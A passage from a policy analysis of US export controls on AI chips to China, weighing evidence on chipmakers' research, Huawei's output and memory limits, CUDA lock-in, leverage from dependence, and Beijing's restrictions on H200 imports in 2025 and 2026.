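The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost within three years. Their total number of customers fell, their number of American customers did not change significantly, and the share of their customers in the European Union or in allied Asian countries did not grow. If manufacturers elsewhere could easily have used the same goods, the suppliers should have recovered at least some of the lost business by selling to them.

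Both versions of the New York Fed study *Securing Technological Leadership?* estimate that export controls on chips reduced the market value of US companies by 130 billion dollars. The February 2025 revision is the latest listed in the study's catalogue entry. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that Federal Reserve researchers found a loss of more than 150 billion. The study covers suppliers in many industries, chiefly electronics and industrial machinery, not only chipmakers.

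These results are a weak guide to AI chips during a boom. The share-price data end in 2022, the year the AI chip controls began. The listings also restricted particular buyers, whereas the chip controls restrict a product for every buyer in China. Most importantly, the typical supplier in the study had trouble finding new customers, while Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill. In September 2026, Nvidia's board added 150 billion dollars to its share buyback programme, more than the study's estimated loss for all 156 suppliers combined.

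### Did chipmakers cut research?

Unlike that study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* measured research spending. It covered the 30 companies in a leading American index of semiconductor shares. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, used executives' statements to investors to sort the companies into three groups: those affected when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, those affected by the controls of October 2022, and those affected by neither. Schumacher then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after the controls, weighting every company equally so that the largest would not dominate.

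| Controls | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| AI chip and chipmaking controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent applications rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. Patent offices publish applications about 18 months after they are filed, so Schumacher could not make the same comparison for 2022. None of the executives told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

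This result does not show that controls encourage research. Most of the companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 were selling to AI data centres, a market that was growing much faster than the rest of the industry. CSIS offers this growth as one explanation, along with government subsidies, close ties to innovative customers and the strong market position of leading companies. The choice of companies may also make the result look better than it should, because Schumacher used the index as it stood in September 2024, and a chipmaker that the controls had badly damaged might already have dropped out of it. Executives also have good reasons to sound confident about research when they talk to investors.

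The New York Fed and CSIS results are compatible, because a company can lose profit without cutting research. Between August and October 2026, Nvidia returned 28.1 billion dollars to shareholders and had operating expenses of 9.2 billion, 57 percent more than a year earlier. Research is only part of those expenses, so Nvidia could have paid for much more of it without selling another chip to China. Lost Chinese orders will not leave Nvidia short of cash for research, so they can reduce it only by making some projects look less profitable.

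### Export controls as a tax on research

Chipmakers spend a great deal designing a chip before they sell the first one. Every additional sale helps pay for that design, so market size affects research. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) argues on these grounds that trade policy should protect chipmakers' access to foreign customers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chipmaker is considering two designs that would each cost $1 billion. It expects the safer design to earn $3 billion outside China and $500 million in China, so it will go ahead even without Chinese customers. It expects the riskier design to earn $900 million outside China and $200 million in China, so it will cancel that design if it can't sell there. If demand for the safer chip were booming, total research spending could still rise quickly, and CSIS's comparison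 would not show the cancelled project.

Law professors Bloomfield and Gordon call this effect an export-control tax. The United States wants a technological lead, relies on private companies to produce it, and then reduces what those companies can earn from it. The companies lose enough money that they press the government to relax the rules, so policy swings between strict and lenient. China can stockpile equipment and rent advanced chips remotely in the lenient periods, while American companies never get a stable market to invest for. In June 2026 the government also used export controls to bar foreigners, including those in the United States, from using Anthropic's latest models, which in practice forced Anthropic to shut the models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

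Bloomfield and Gordon contrast this with the Cold War, when broad controls on sales to the Soviet Union and China lasted for decades. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and businesses paid for 33 percent. US defence spending alone funded more than a third of research worldwide. Only NASA and the Defense Department bought semiconductors in the first four years of production. A company that lost sales in the East had little reason to anger the government by opposing the controls, because the government was a customer that paid for its research.

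By 2024, businesses paid for 75 percent of American research and the federal government paid for 19 percent. Federal purchases make up less than 1 percent of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm. Nvidia reports no revenue as a direct federal contractor, though it may have classified work. Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

Federal money probably does not explain all of the difference. American companies also had less to lose in the Soviet bloc, which was a much smaller market for electronics than China is now. The 2022 figure no longer describes Nvidia's AI business, where licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of company revenue in the best recent quarter. Nvidia's interest in China now depends more on the sales it hopes to make there than on its current sales.

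Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries. They expect the credits, which the government can tie to research spending, to replace some of the incentive to innovate that companies lose with the Chinese market. They also expect the credits to weaken companies' opposition to the controls, so that the government could keep the same rules for longer.

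### Sold-out chips and rich companies

One objection is that chipmakers already sell everything they can make. Nvidia (2025) announced in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out". In August 2026 it warned of memory shortages while forecasting that revenue would grow by 70 percent in its next financial year, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). If factories have no spare capacity, Chinese demand raises prices and profits but doesn't increase the number of chips made, and ending sales to China should hardly affect innovation.

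Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing a market may not reduce output in the short run. But they argue that companies decide on research and new factories years ahead, and that economists have repeatedly found that the most productive companies invest more in invention when their markets grow. They infer that these companies invest less in invention when export controls shrink their markets.

The reply is reasonable for decisions about 2030, since Nvidia's growing supply commitments show that capacity expands. It is weaker as an estimate of present harm, because customers outside China have more than doubled Nvidia's revenue in a year, so the market its engineers are designing for has grown despite the controls. Even in a long-term plan, Chinese demand can have an influence only if Nvidia expects both Washington and Beijing to still allow the sales when the chip is ready.

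The other objection is that tax credits would give public money to some of the world's richest companies just for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this "has some force". They answer that the credits are meant to protect the country's lead, not to compensate shareholders, and that past programmes suggest a government can aim subsidies narrowly at research.

The two proposed aims of the credits would require very different amounts of money. To preserve research, the government would need to pay only enough to rescue projects like the riskier design in the example, but making Nvidia indifferent to selling in China would mean replacing the profit it thinks it could earn there. Huang estimates annual sales of 50 billion dollars, which at Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75 percent would yield roughly 37 billion dollars a year before operating costs and tax. A modest credit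 could therefore protect some research and still leave Nvidia with a strong reason to lobby the president to allow sales to China.

A credit for all research would also pay for much that companies would have done anyway, as the 68 percent rise in the CSIS data suggests. Marco Macchiavelli, a finance scholar and co-author of the New York Fed study, has a related concern about subsidies to bring chip production home. In the published debate *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, he warns that support for inefficient "national champions" such as Intel could waste taxpayers' money and expand companies that are far behind the leaders.

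### When a larger market also serves security

In the same debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS agree with Macchiavelli that controls reduce American companies' profits, but argue that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more. An American chipmaker could earn less and still extend its lead if the controls slow its Chinese competitors more than they slow its own research. It could also earn more from sales to China while its lead shrinks.

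A chipmaker's sale to China therefore serves security only if it leads to research that would not otherwise happen and that research adds more to the American lead than the chips take away. In the previous section's invented example, when the Chinese buyer had few substitutes, the chipmaker gained 5 million dollars from a sale whose harm exceeded its benefits by 12 million. Even if the chipmaker spent its whole gain on new research, that research would have to add more than 12 million dollars in security benefits to justify the sale, or more than 2.40 dollars for every dollar spent.

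The case for selling chips to China to fund research is weak for Nvidia in late 2026. The company has plenty of other customers, returns three times its operating expenses to shareholders and forecasts no revenue from China. The case is stronger for sales to friendly countries, because a customer in Germany or India can help pay for the next design without giving the chips to a rival.

The argument that licensing hurts chipmakers' research would become stronger if the AI boom ended. With idle factories and falling orders, Nvidia would be more like the suppliers in the New York Fed study, and a large Chinese order might save a project that the company would otherwise cancel. The chips could still do as much harm, so the government would face a harder choice between protecting Nvidia's research and limiting China's computing power.

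## Whether selling chips keeps the buyer dependent

Chipmakers also argue that selling to China protects the American lead regardless of how they spend the revenue, because Chinese companies that can buy American chips will keep building on American technology and buy less from Huawei. Jensen Huang argued this for years as Nvidia's chief executive. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

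If Huang is right, the same sale earns Nvidia a profit and slows an American rival, so the company's interest and the nation's coincide. The argument has five premises:

1. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips buy Chinese ones instead.
2. Those purchases help Chinese makers design better chips.
3. Chinese makers can produce enough chips to replace the American ones.
4. American sales would take business from Chinese makers and slow them down.
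5. The resulting dependence is worth more to the United States than the computing power China gains.

Supporters of the Trump administration's 2025 decision to license the H20 spoke of keeping Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", according to CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025). Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) describes the decision to allow H200 sales as a similar attempt to hook Chinese companies so that they would not develop capable chips of their own. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a think tank with corporate donors, argues that the controls are hurting the United States.

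Most of the opponents also work at Washington think tanks. Janet Egan wrote the CNAS article to rebut the addiction claim. FDD's *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025) argues that the claim ignores the Chinese Communist Party's stated aim of technological self-reliance. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* compares the claim to the expectations of business leaders who decades ago thought their products would become the Chinese standard and instead gave up American leadership in other industries.

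### Where Chinese buyers turn when they cannot get American chips

Chinese companies already buy many domestic chips. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites the market research firm IDC, which counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million and Chinese makers 1.65 million, including 812,000 from Huawei and 265,000 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TrendForce projected domestic suppliers would take about half of the Chinese market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

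Chinese chips are therefore usable substitutes for at least some work. But a refused H200 adds a Chinese sale only if a Chinese maker has a chip to sell. Huawei cannot meet demand and recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

The shortage matters because American chips can fill it without displacing Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese companies want 150 chips and Chinese makers can produce 100. If American companies sell them 40, Chinese makers still sell all 100, and China ends up with 140 chips instead of 100. If American companies sell 80, Chinese buyers need only 70 domestic chips, so Chinese makers lose 30 sales, but the other 50 American chips still add to China's total. In the earlier model, *s*, the share of the computing power sold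 that the buyer would have obtained anyway, is zero for the sale of 40 chips and 37.5 percent for the sale of 80.

During a shortage, refusing an export license mostly helps Huawei raise its prices rather than sell more chips. Some of the buyers who are turned away rent computing power abroad, buy smuggled chips or go without.

### What Chinese companies did after the 2007 China Rule

Higher prices give Chinese makers more money for research, but they may not invent anything useful with it. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' study of a 2007 US rule known as the China Rule. It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. Many exporters could not work out their customers' ties to the armed forces, so they avoided doubtful sales.

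BIS first proposed restricting 77 product groups. After public comments, it reviewed how useful each one was to the military, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It then dropped 18 groups and restricted the other 59.

The economists compared companies that lost access with importers of the 18 dropped products that had imported none of the 59 restricted ones before 2007. Both groups had relied on foreign goods that BIS considered sensitive, so they had more in common than two Chinese manufacturers picked at random. The estimated effect is the change after 2007 among companies that lost access, minus the change in the comparison group. The economists also compared companies within the same county and adjusted for differences in earlier sales growth, research and patenting.

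| Outcome | Estimated effect, relative to the level before 2007 |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications, all subjects | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
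| Sales | −3.4% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted goods | +361% |

The affected companies lost some sales but applied for more patents, both for technology related to the goods they could no longer import and in unrelated fields. Among their Chinese suppliers, patenting clearly increased only for technology related to the restricted goods.

The 361 percent rise among suppliers amounts to only 0.07 extra applications per supplier a year, which implies a rise from about 2 applications per hundred suppliers to about 9. The economists identified suppliers from tax invoices issued in 2014, the earliest available. By then, suppliers that had failed to replace the imports may have lost those customers, so the sample may favour the successful ones.

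The rise in the importing companies' patents is more certain than the rise in their research spending. When the economists paired each affected company with a very similar unaffected one, patent applications still rose clearly, but the increase was no longer statistically significant for research spending. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which makes simple copying of foreign designs a less likely explanation.

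BIS chose the 59 products mainly for their military usefulness, and Beijing may have wanted to support research on the same goods for the same reason. The increase was clear among private companies, but the sample had too few state-owned companies to tell whether it occurred among them too.

### How far the 2007 result applies to AI chips

The study is useful for understanding why a company that loses a foreign supplier might invent a replacement. Alibaba and Baidu, both large users of AI chips, now have their own chip units. The domestic suppliers in the study correspond roughly to Huawei and the companies that make its processors and memory.

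The study is a weaker guide to production, because the China Rule took particular goods away from particular users, whereas the current controls also cover the foreign tools and memory Chinese companies need to make replacements. Huawei can design a better chip and still have no factory that can mass-produce it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and expects that gap to last through 2030 because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

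Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

Huawei's reaction to the memory shortage resembles what Liu and colleagues found. It designed the Ascend 950PR chip, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that the Chinese company CXMT already makes in volume. Huawei can therefore produce the 950PR in large numbers, but the chip exchanges data with its memory only half as fast as the previous model, the 910C. That makes it suitable for processing a user's request to an AI model, which takes a lot of calculation, but much less suitable for generating the answer, which needs fast memory.

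The 2007 study also measures the effect of a government withdrawing goods, not of offering them again. By January 2026 Chinese chip designers had worked under US restrictions for years, and they would keep what they had learned despite new licences for the H200. The sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 had also given Chinese customers a reason to doubt that the licences would last. So although the claim that restrictions encourage Chinese innovation has good support, the study does not show that lifting them would discourage it.

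### How many AI chips China can make

In the best-known comparison of American sales with Chinese production, 900,000 H200s equal about two years of Chinese output. That figure is the initial ceiling under the January 2026 rule, as calculated in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). Egan and James Sanders estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s outside China and that American customers had bought 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million. Half of that is 850,000. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that fits both the rule and the import duty, adds the equivalent of about 40,000, which brings the total to roughly 900,000. If BIS approved every model the rule allows, the ceiling would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) later put the likely maximum at one million chips.

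IAPS got the two-year figure by dividing the 900,000 by the Institute for Progress's range for Chinese output, which has a midpoint of about 417,000 H200 equivalents a year. CNAS forecast a similar 390,000 for 2026. It averaged one forecast of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips with another of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a more powerful model, then converted the result into H200 equivalents by total processing performance (TPP).

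Huawei has overtaken both forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That also equals 880,000 H200s, which have the same processor as the H100 but better memory. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at 80 percent, which implies about 1.1 million H200 equivalents for all Chinese makers.

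| Estimate | Annual output in H200 equivalents | Time needed to make the equivalent of 900,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese makers, low estimate that IAPS cites | 227,400 | 4.0 years |
| All Chinese makers, high estimate that IAPS cites | 606,400 | 1.5 years |
| All Chinese makers in 2026, CNAS | 390,000 | 2.3 years |
| Huawei in 2026, Epoch AI | 880,000 | 1.0 year |
| All Chinese makers in 2026, implied by Epoch AI | 1,100,000 | 10 months |
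| Huawei in 2026 with only Chinese HBM, calculated from Epoch AI | 120,000 | 7.4 years |

The newest figures therefore shorten the two years to about ten months. Other forecasts also point to rapid growth. In April 2026, DIGITIMES (2026) expected Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips that year, 136 percent more than in 2025.

The last row of the table shows how fragile this output is. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use foreign memory from stockpiles or smugglers, and another 750,000 are 950PRs with slower memory. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. If the stockpile runs out before CXMT can make enough HBM, Huawei will have to smuggle more memory, sell more chips with slow memory or make fewer chips. Epoch AI stresses that its estimate of smuggling is highly speculative. The table compares theoretical peak speeds, and Huawei's chips probably fall short of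 theirs in practice because its software is weaker.

Opponents of sales often compare Huawei with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated 4 percent using assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei. These comparisons measure the American lead, but to replace American chips in China, Chinese makers need to satisfy only Chinese customers.

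Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet domestic demand. Huawei has raised its prices. It also admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply cannot keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies would buy more than 2 million American chips in a year if Washington set no limits (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

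Whether Chinese makers can produce enough AI chips by 2030 depends mostly on memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Epoch AI expects CXMT to more than triple its capacity for high-bandwidth memory between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, 14 to 20 times its output in 2026. Chinese makers therefore can't replace American chips in 2026, and the claim that they could by 2030 depends on a forecast about memory factories that are still at an early stage.

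### Whether American sales would slow Huawei

If Huawei already sells every chip it makes, importing a moderate number of H200s into China will not leave it with unsold stock. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) concludes that American sales would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its chip industry. It predicts that Beijing will keep up demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips, whatever Washington allows.

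The 2025 figures fit that view. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China that year, and Huawei still sold 812,000. Huawei's output is now on course to nearly double. It might have grown faster without Nvidia, but Nvidia's sales did not stop it from expanding.

American sales could still reduce Huawei's income by giving its customers an alternative. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If competition from the H200 forced it to cut prices by a hypothetical 20 percent, it would lose $2.4 billion a year. But the Chinese government already subsidises its chip industry and could make up the difference, so Huawei might not have to cut its research budget.

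The most convincing argument that American sales could slow Huawei is that they could reduce the experience it gains from demanding customers. A subsidy cannot easily buy that experience, and it matters even when Huawei's chips are sold out. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to a cycle in which leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and find bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in its software and next design. Export controls could start the same cycle for Huawei by moving more Chinese AI work onto its chips. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, argues that large H200 purchases could weaken Chinese developers' incentive to adapt their software to local hardware. Nobody has measured the size of the effect.

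### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

CUDA is the software platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for tasks other than drawing images. Nvidia has worked on it for nearly two decades. It includes large libraries of ready-made code for common calculations, so programmers do not have to write instructions for each part of the chip.

A company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei has to adapt its programs from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. It must also check that the results are still correct and find out why some calculations run slowly. Small differences in software can leave much of a chip's capacity unused. Epoch AI cites a test in which identical Nvidia chips produced nearly five times as much text with one program for running AI models as with another.

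Switching away from Nvidia is hardest for training. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Switching is easier for running finished models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but that it and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips. CUDA therefore ties Chinese developers to Nvidia mainly for training, where they need the most advanced chips.

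Developers can switch chips if they have a strong enough reason. CNAS points out that Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia to chips from Amazon and Google, and that Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Neither company was under political pressure to leave Nvidia. Chinese developers are, so Egan infers that they can probably leave too. But Google and Amazon can have their designs made in the world's best factories, an advantage Chinese companies lack. A Chinese developer that switches has to rewrite its software for chips that are also slower and scarcer.

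Huawei is trying to make switching to its chips easier. It has published much of CANN's code so that outsiders can improve it, and the Ascend 950 supports the programming model that CUDA uses. Its hardware may also improve sooner than expected. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved up the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters, according to Peddie, which would put a chip comparable to the H200 on sale in early 2027 if Huawei keeps to the new date.

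### Dependence that gives leverage and dependence that gives revenue

Chinese companies can depend on Nvidia's chips without giving the US government leverage over China. Nvidia earns revenue as long as those companies find its chips convenient, but the government gains leverage only if it can credibly threaten to withhold something that China needs and cannot replace in time.

An installed H200 keeps running after a cut-off, so Egan compares AI chips to generators, which their maker cannot control after the sale. Rush Doshi and Chris McGuire go further, arguing that sales use up American leverage by letting China turn a shortage into a stockpile. FDD endorses their view.

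Threatening to stop deliveries would still give Washington some leverage, because AI companies keep needing more chips. Suppose a company buys 100 American chips a year and each stays useful for four years, about as long as AI developers have used recent generations to train leading models. The company then has 400 useful chips at any time. If Washington ends sales, it still has 300 a year later. That is three quarters of what it needs if its needs have not changed, which gives it time to find another supplier, but less than 40 percent if its needs have doubled to 800. The leverage from chip sales therefore depends on how fast Chinese demand grows and how soon Huawei can replace the American chips.

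Washington can also lose its leverage by using it, since each cut-off gives Chinese companies another reason to take on the work of leaving CUDA. Part of Triolo's argument against buying H200s is that the United States has repeatedly shown it is willing to restrict the technology. A promise never to cut off supply would make Chinese companies more willing to depend on Nvidia, but it would also give up the threat that makes their dependence useful to the United States.

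Another difficulty with the argument for selling is that sales can slow Huawei and create leverage at the same time only if Chinese chips are good enough to compete with Nvidia's but not yet good enough to replace them. If Chinese chips are good and plentiful, American sales can take customers from Huawei, but those customers could return after a cut-off. If Chinese chips are poor and scarce, a cut-off would hurt buyers, but American sales take little business from Huawei in the meantime.

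These uncertain gains have to be weighed against the computing power that China would receive. CNAS calculates that 900,000 H200s would have twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre at the end of 2025 and nearly as much as OpenAI had in total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Adding 900,000 H200s to Huawei's output would double China's new supply and reduce that ratio to about 13, which would still be a large American lead.

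Unlimited sales would have a larger effect. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 exports, that advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how American companies use their newer chips. These ratios are based on late-2025 estimates of Chinese output that now look low, so the advantage without exports or smuggling was probably smaller than estimated.

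How many chips are sold therefore matters more than whether sales are allowed. A few hundred thousand chips would do limited harm, but they would ease the shortage only partly, and Huawei would still have as many orders as it could fill. To take many customers from Huawei, American companies would have to sell enough to end the shortage, which would also add the most to China's computing power. The claim that dependence is worth more than the computing power China would gain has little support for 2026.

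The balance could change around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario assumes. American chips would then mostly replace Chinese ones, so each sale would add less to China's computing power and take more business from Huawei. The United States would still earn revenue and somewhat weaken Huawei, but it would have very little leverage because China could manage without American chips. Falling prices for Huawei's Ascend chips would be an early sign, because they would suggest that Huawei had begun to compete for customers instead of rationing chips among them.

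## Why China restricts chips that the United States will license

Beijing has turned away most of the chips that Washington has approved for sale to China. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but by November 2026 probably no more than about 100,000 H200s had reached the mainland. The argument that sales keep China dependent holds only if Chinese companies are free to buy whatever Washington approves.

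### Who in China wants American chips

Chinese AI and cloud companies want the best chips they can get now. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering letting them buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. Prices also suggest a shortage. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a mainland quote for an eight-H200 server had roughly tripled in a year by late October. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned, because the supply of AI chips was limited.

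Chinese chipmakers gain when their domestic customers cannot buy from Nvidia. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. US licensing and state support for domestic chips both helped, but the company's accounts do not show how much each contributed.

Some companies are on both sides. Alibaba's cloud business wants H200s, while its chip unit, T-Head, competes with Nvidia.

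The central government wants Chinese AI models to keep up with American ones, but also a chip industry that can manage without American technology. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buys an H200, it gets the computing power, while the country bears any harm to its self-reliance. Beijing therefore has a reason to restrict such purchases even when they benefit the buyer. Washington has a similar reason to restrict Nvidia's profitable sales.

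### The H20 in 2025

The US government agreed in July 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 chip again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden features that would give outsiders access) in the chip. In its notice, the regulator mentioned calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

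Around the same time, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The warnings were strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports.

Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers between May and July. In August, Fortune (2025) reported, the company said it could sell as much as $5 billion worth in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Actual sales were about $50 million, or 1 percent of that. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, blamed Chinese competition as well as geopolitics, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), so the low sales can't be attributed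 to Beijing's warnings alone.

### The H200 in 2026

Beijing acted on the H200 before BIS published its rule. By 8 January 2026, the Chinese government had asked some companies to pause their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). It was also considering a quota requiring buyers of Nvidia's chips to buy domestic chips too, according to The Decoder (2026).

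On 13 January Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week customs authorities told the agents who handle import paperwork that the chip could not enter China. MEXC's *China’s customs agents told Nvidia’s H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, quotes an unnamed source calling the instructions "basically a ban for now". Research with universities was one possible exception, according to HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. Officials did not define "necessary", so they could relax the limits later without reversing a formal decision.

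In July, Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

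Even approved buyers could import only some of the H200s Washington allowed. BIS had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each. By mid-August each had received about 10,000, and Beijing wanted them to keep their H200s outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. But Hong Kong has too few data centres to take large numbers of H200s. Its power supply is also a concern, according to now Finance.

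| Period | Beijing's policy | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Regulator questions Nvidia about the H20 on 31 July | No H20s |
| August to October 2025 | Notices discourage H20 purchases; customs steps up checks | About $50 million of H20s |
| January 2026 | Officials tell companies to avoid the H200; customs refuses entry | No reported H200s |
| By 14 July 2026 | Government plans limited approvals | "Minimal" H200 exports, according to Under Secretary Kessler |
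| By mid-August 2026 | Commission approves purchases case by case | About 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| By mid-November 2026 | Government withholds approval for large imports | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |

Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress about the exports on 14 July, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) puts H200 sales to China-based customers at less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue between May and July, or less than $890 million.

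Nobody has published a total for H200s in mainland China. Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, according to AsiaOne, so if each received 10,000, the total would be 100,000. Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China between August and October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be a similar number, 80,000 H200s, though some may not have left Hong Kong.

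Nvidia has probably not recorded most of the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong as sales to China. Its sales of licensed chips to China since May total less than $3.3 billion, which would be only $5,500 per chip if they covered every chip in Hong Kong. Nvidia or its distributors may therefore have borne much of the cost of Beijing's refusal, even though the US government had licensed the sales.

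### What the refusals reveal

Beijing gave most of these instructions in meetings and private notices, so outsiders have to infer its motives from what it allowed and what it blocked.

The aim of protecting domestic chipmakers best explains China's conditions on H200 purchases. A government worried mainly about its own chip industry would ask buyers why they could not use a Chinese chip, and might consider requiring them to buy domestic chips along with Nvidia's. Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so protection would help it more in later years than now. If ByteDance's engineers write software for H200s in the meantime, Huawei will have fewer experienced users when it has enough chips to sell.

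The number of chips under discussion in July fits this view. About 200,000 H200s would equal 18 percent of the Chinese output that Epoch AI's estimates imply for 2026. That would be enough to help a few leading developers but not to end the shortage. Analysts told Feng that the approvals would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers developed better products. Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

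Fear of surveillance explains China's treatment of the H20 better than its treatment of the H200. It explains why the 2025 notices were strictest about government and security work, but not why Beijing would let Tencent use H200s in Hong Kong, where a backdoor could expose the company's data as easily as in Shenzhen. Restricting where the chips are used might still protect sensitive mainland networks. The regulator also had another reason to raise security concerns, because a public inquiry into a chip's security discourages buyers without a formal ban.

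A government that feared a sudden cut-off of foreign chips would normally stockpile them, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory chips. Refusing H200s protects China from a cut-off only if buying them would delay the move to Chinese hardware and software. In that case, fear of a cut-off leads to much the same policy as a desire to protect Huawei.

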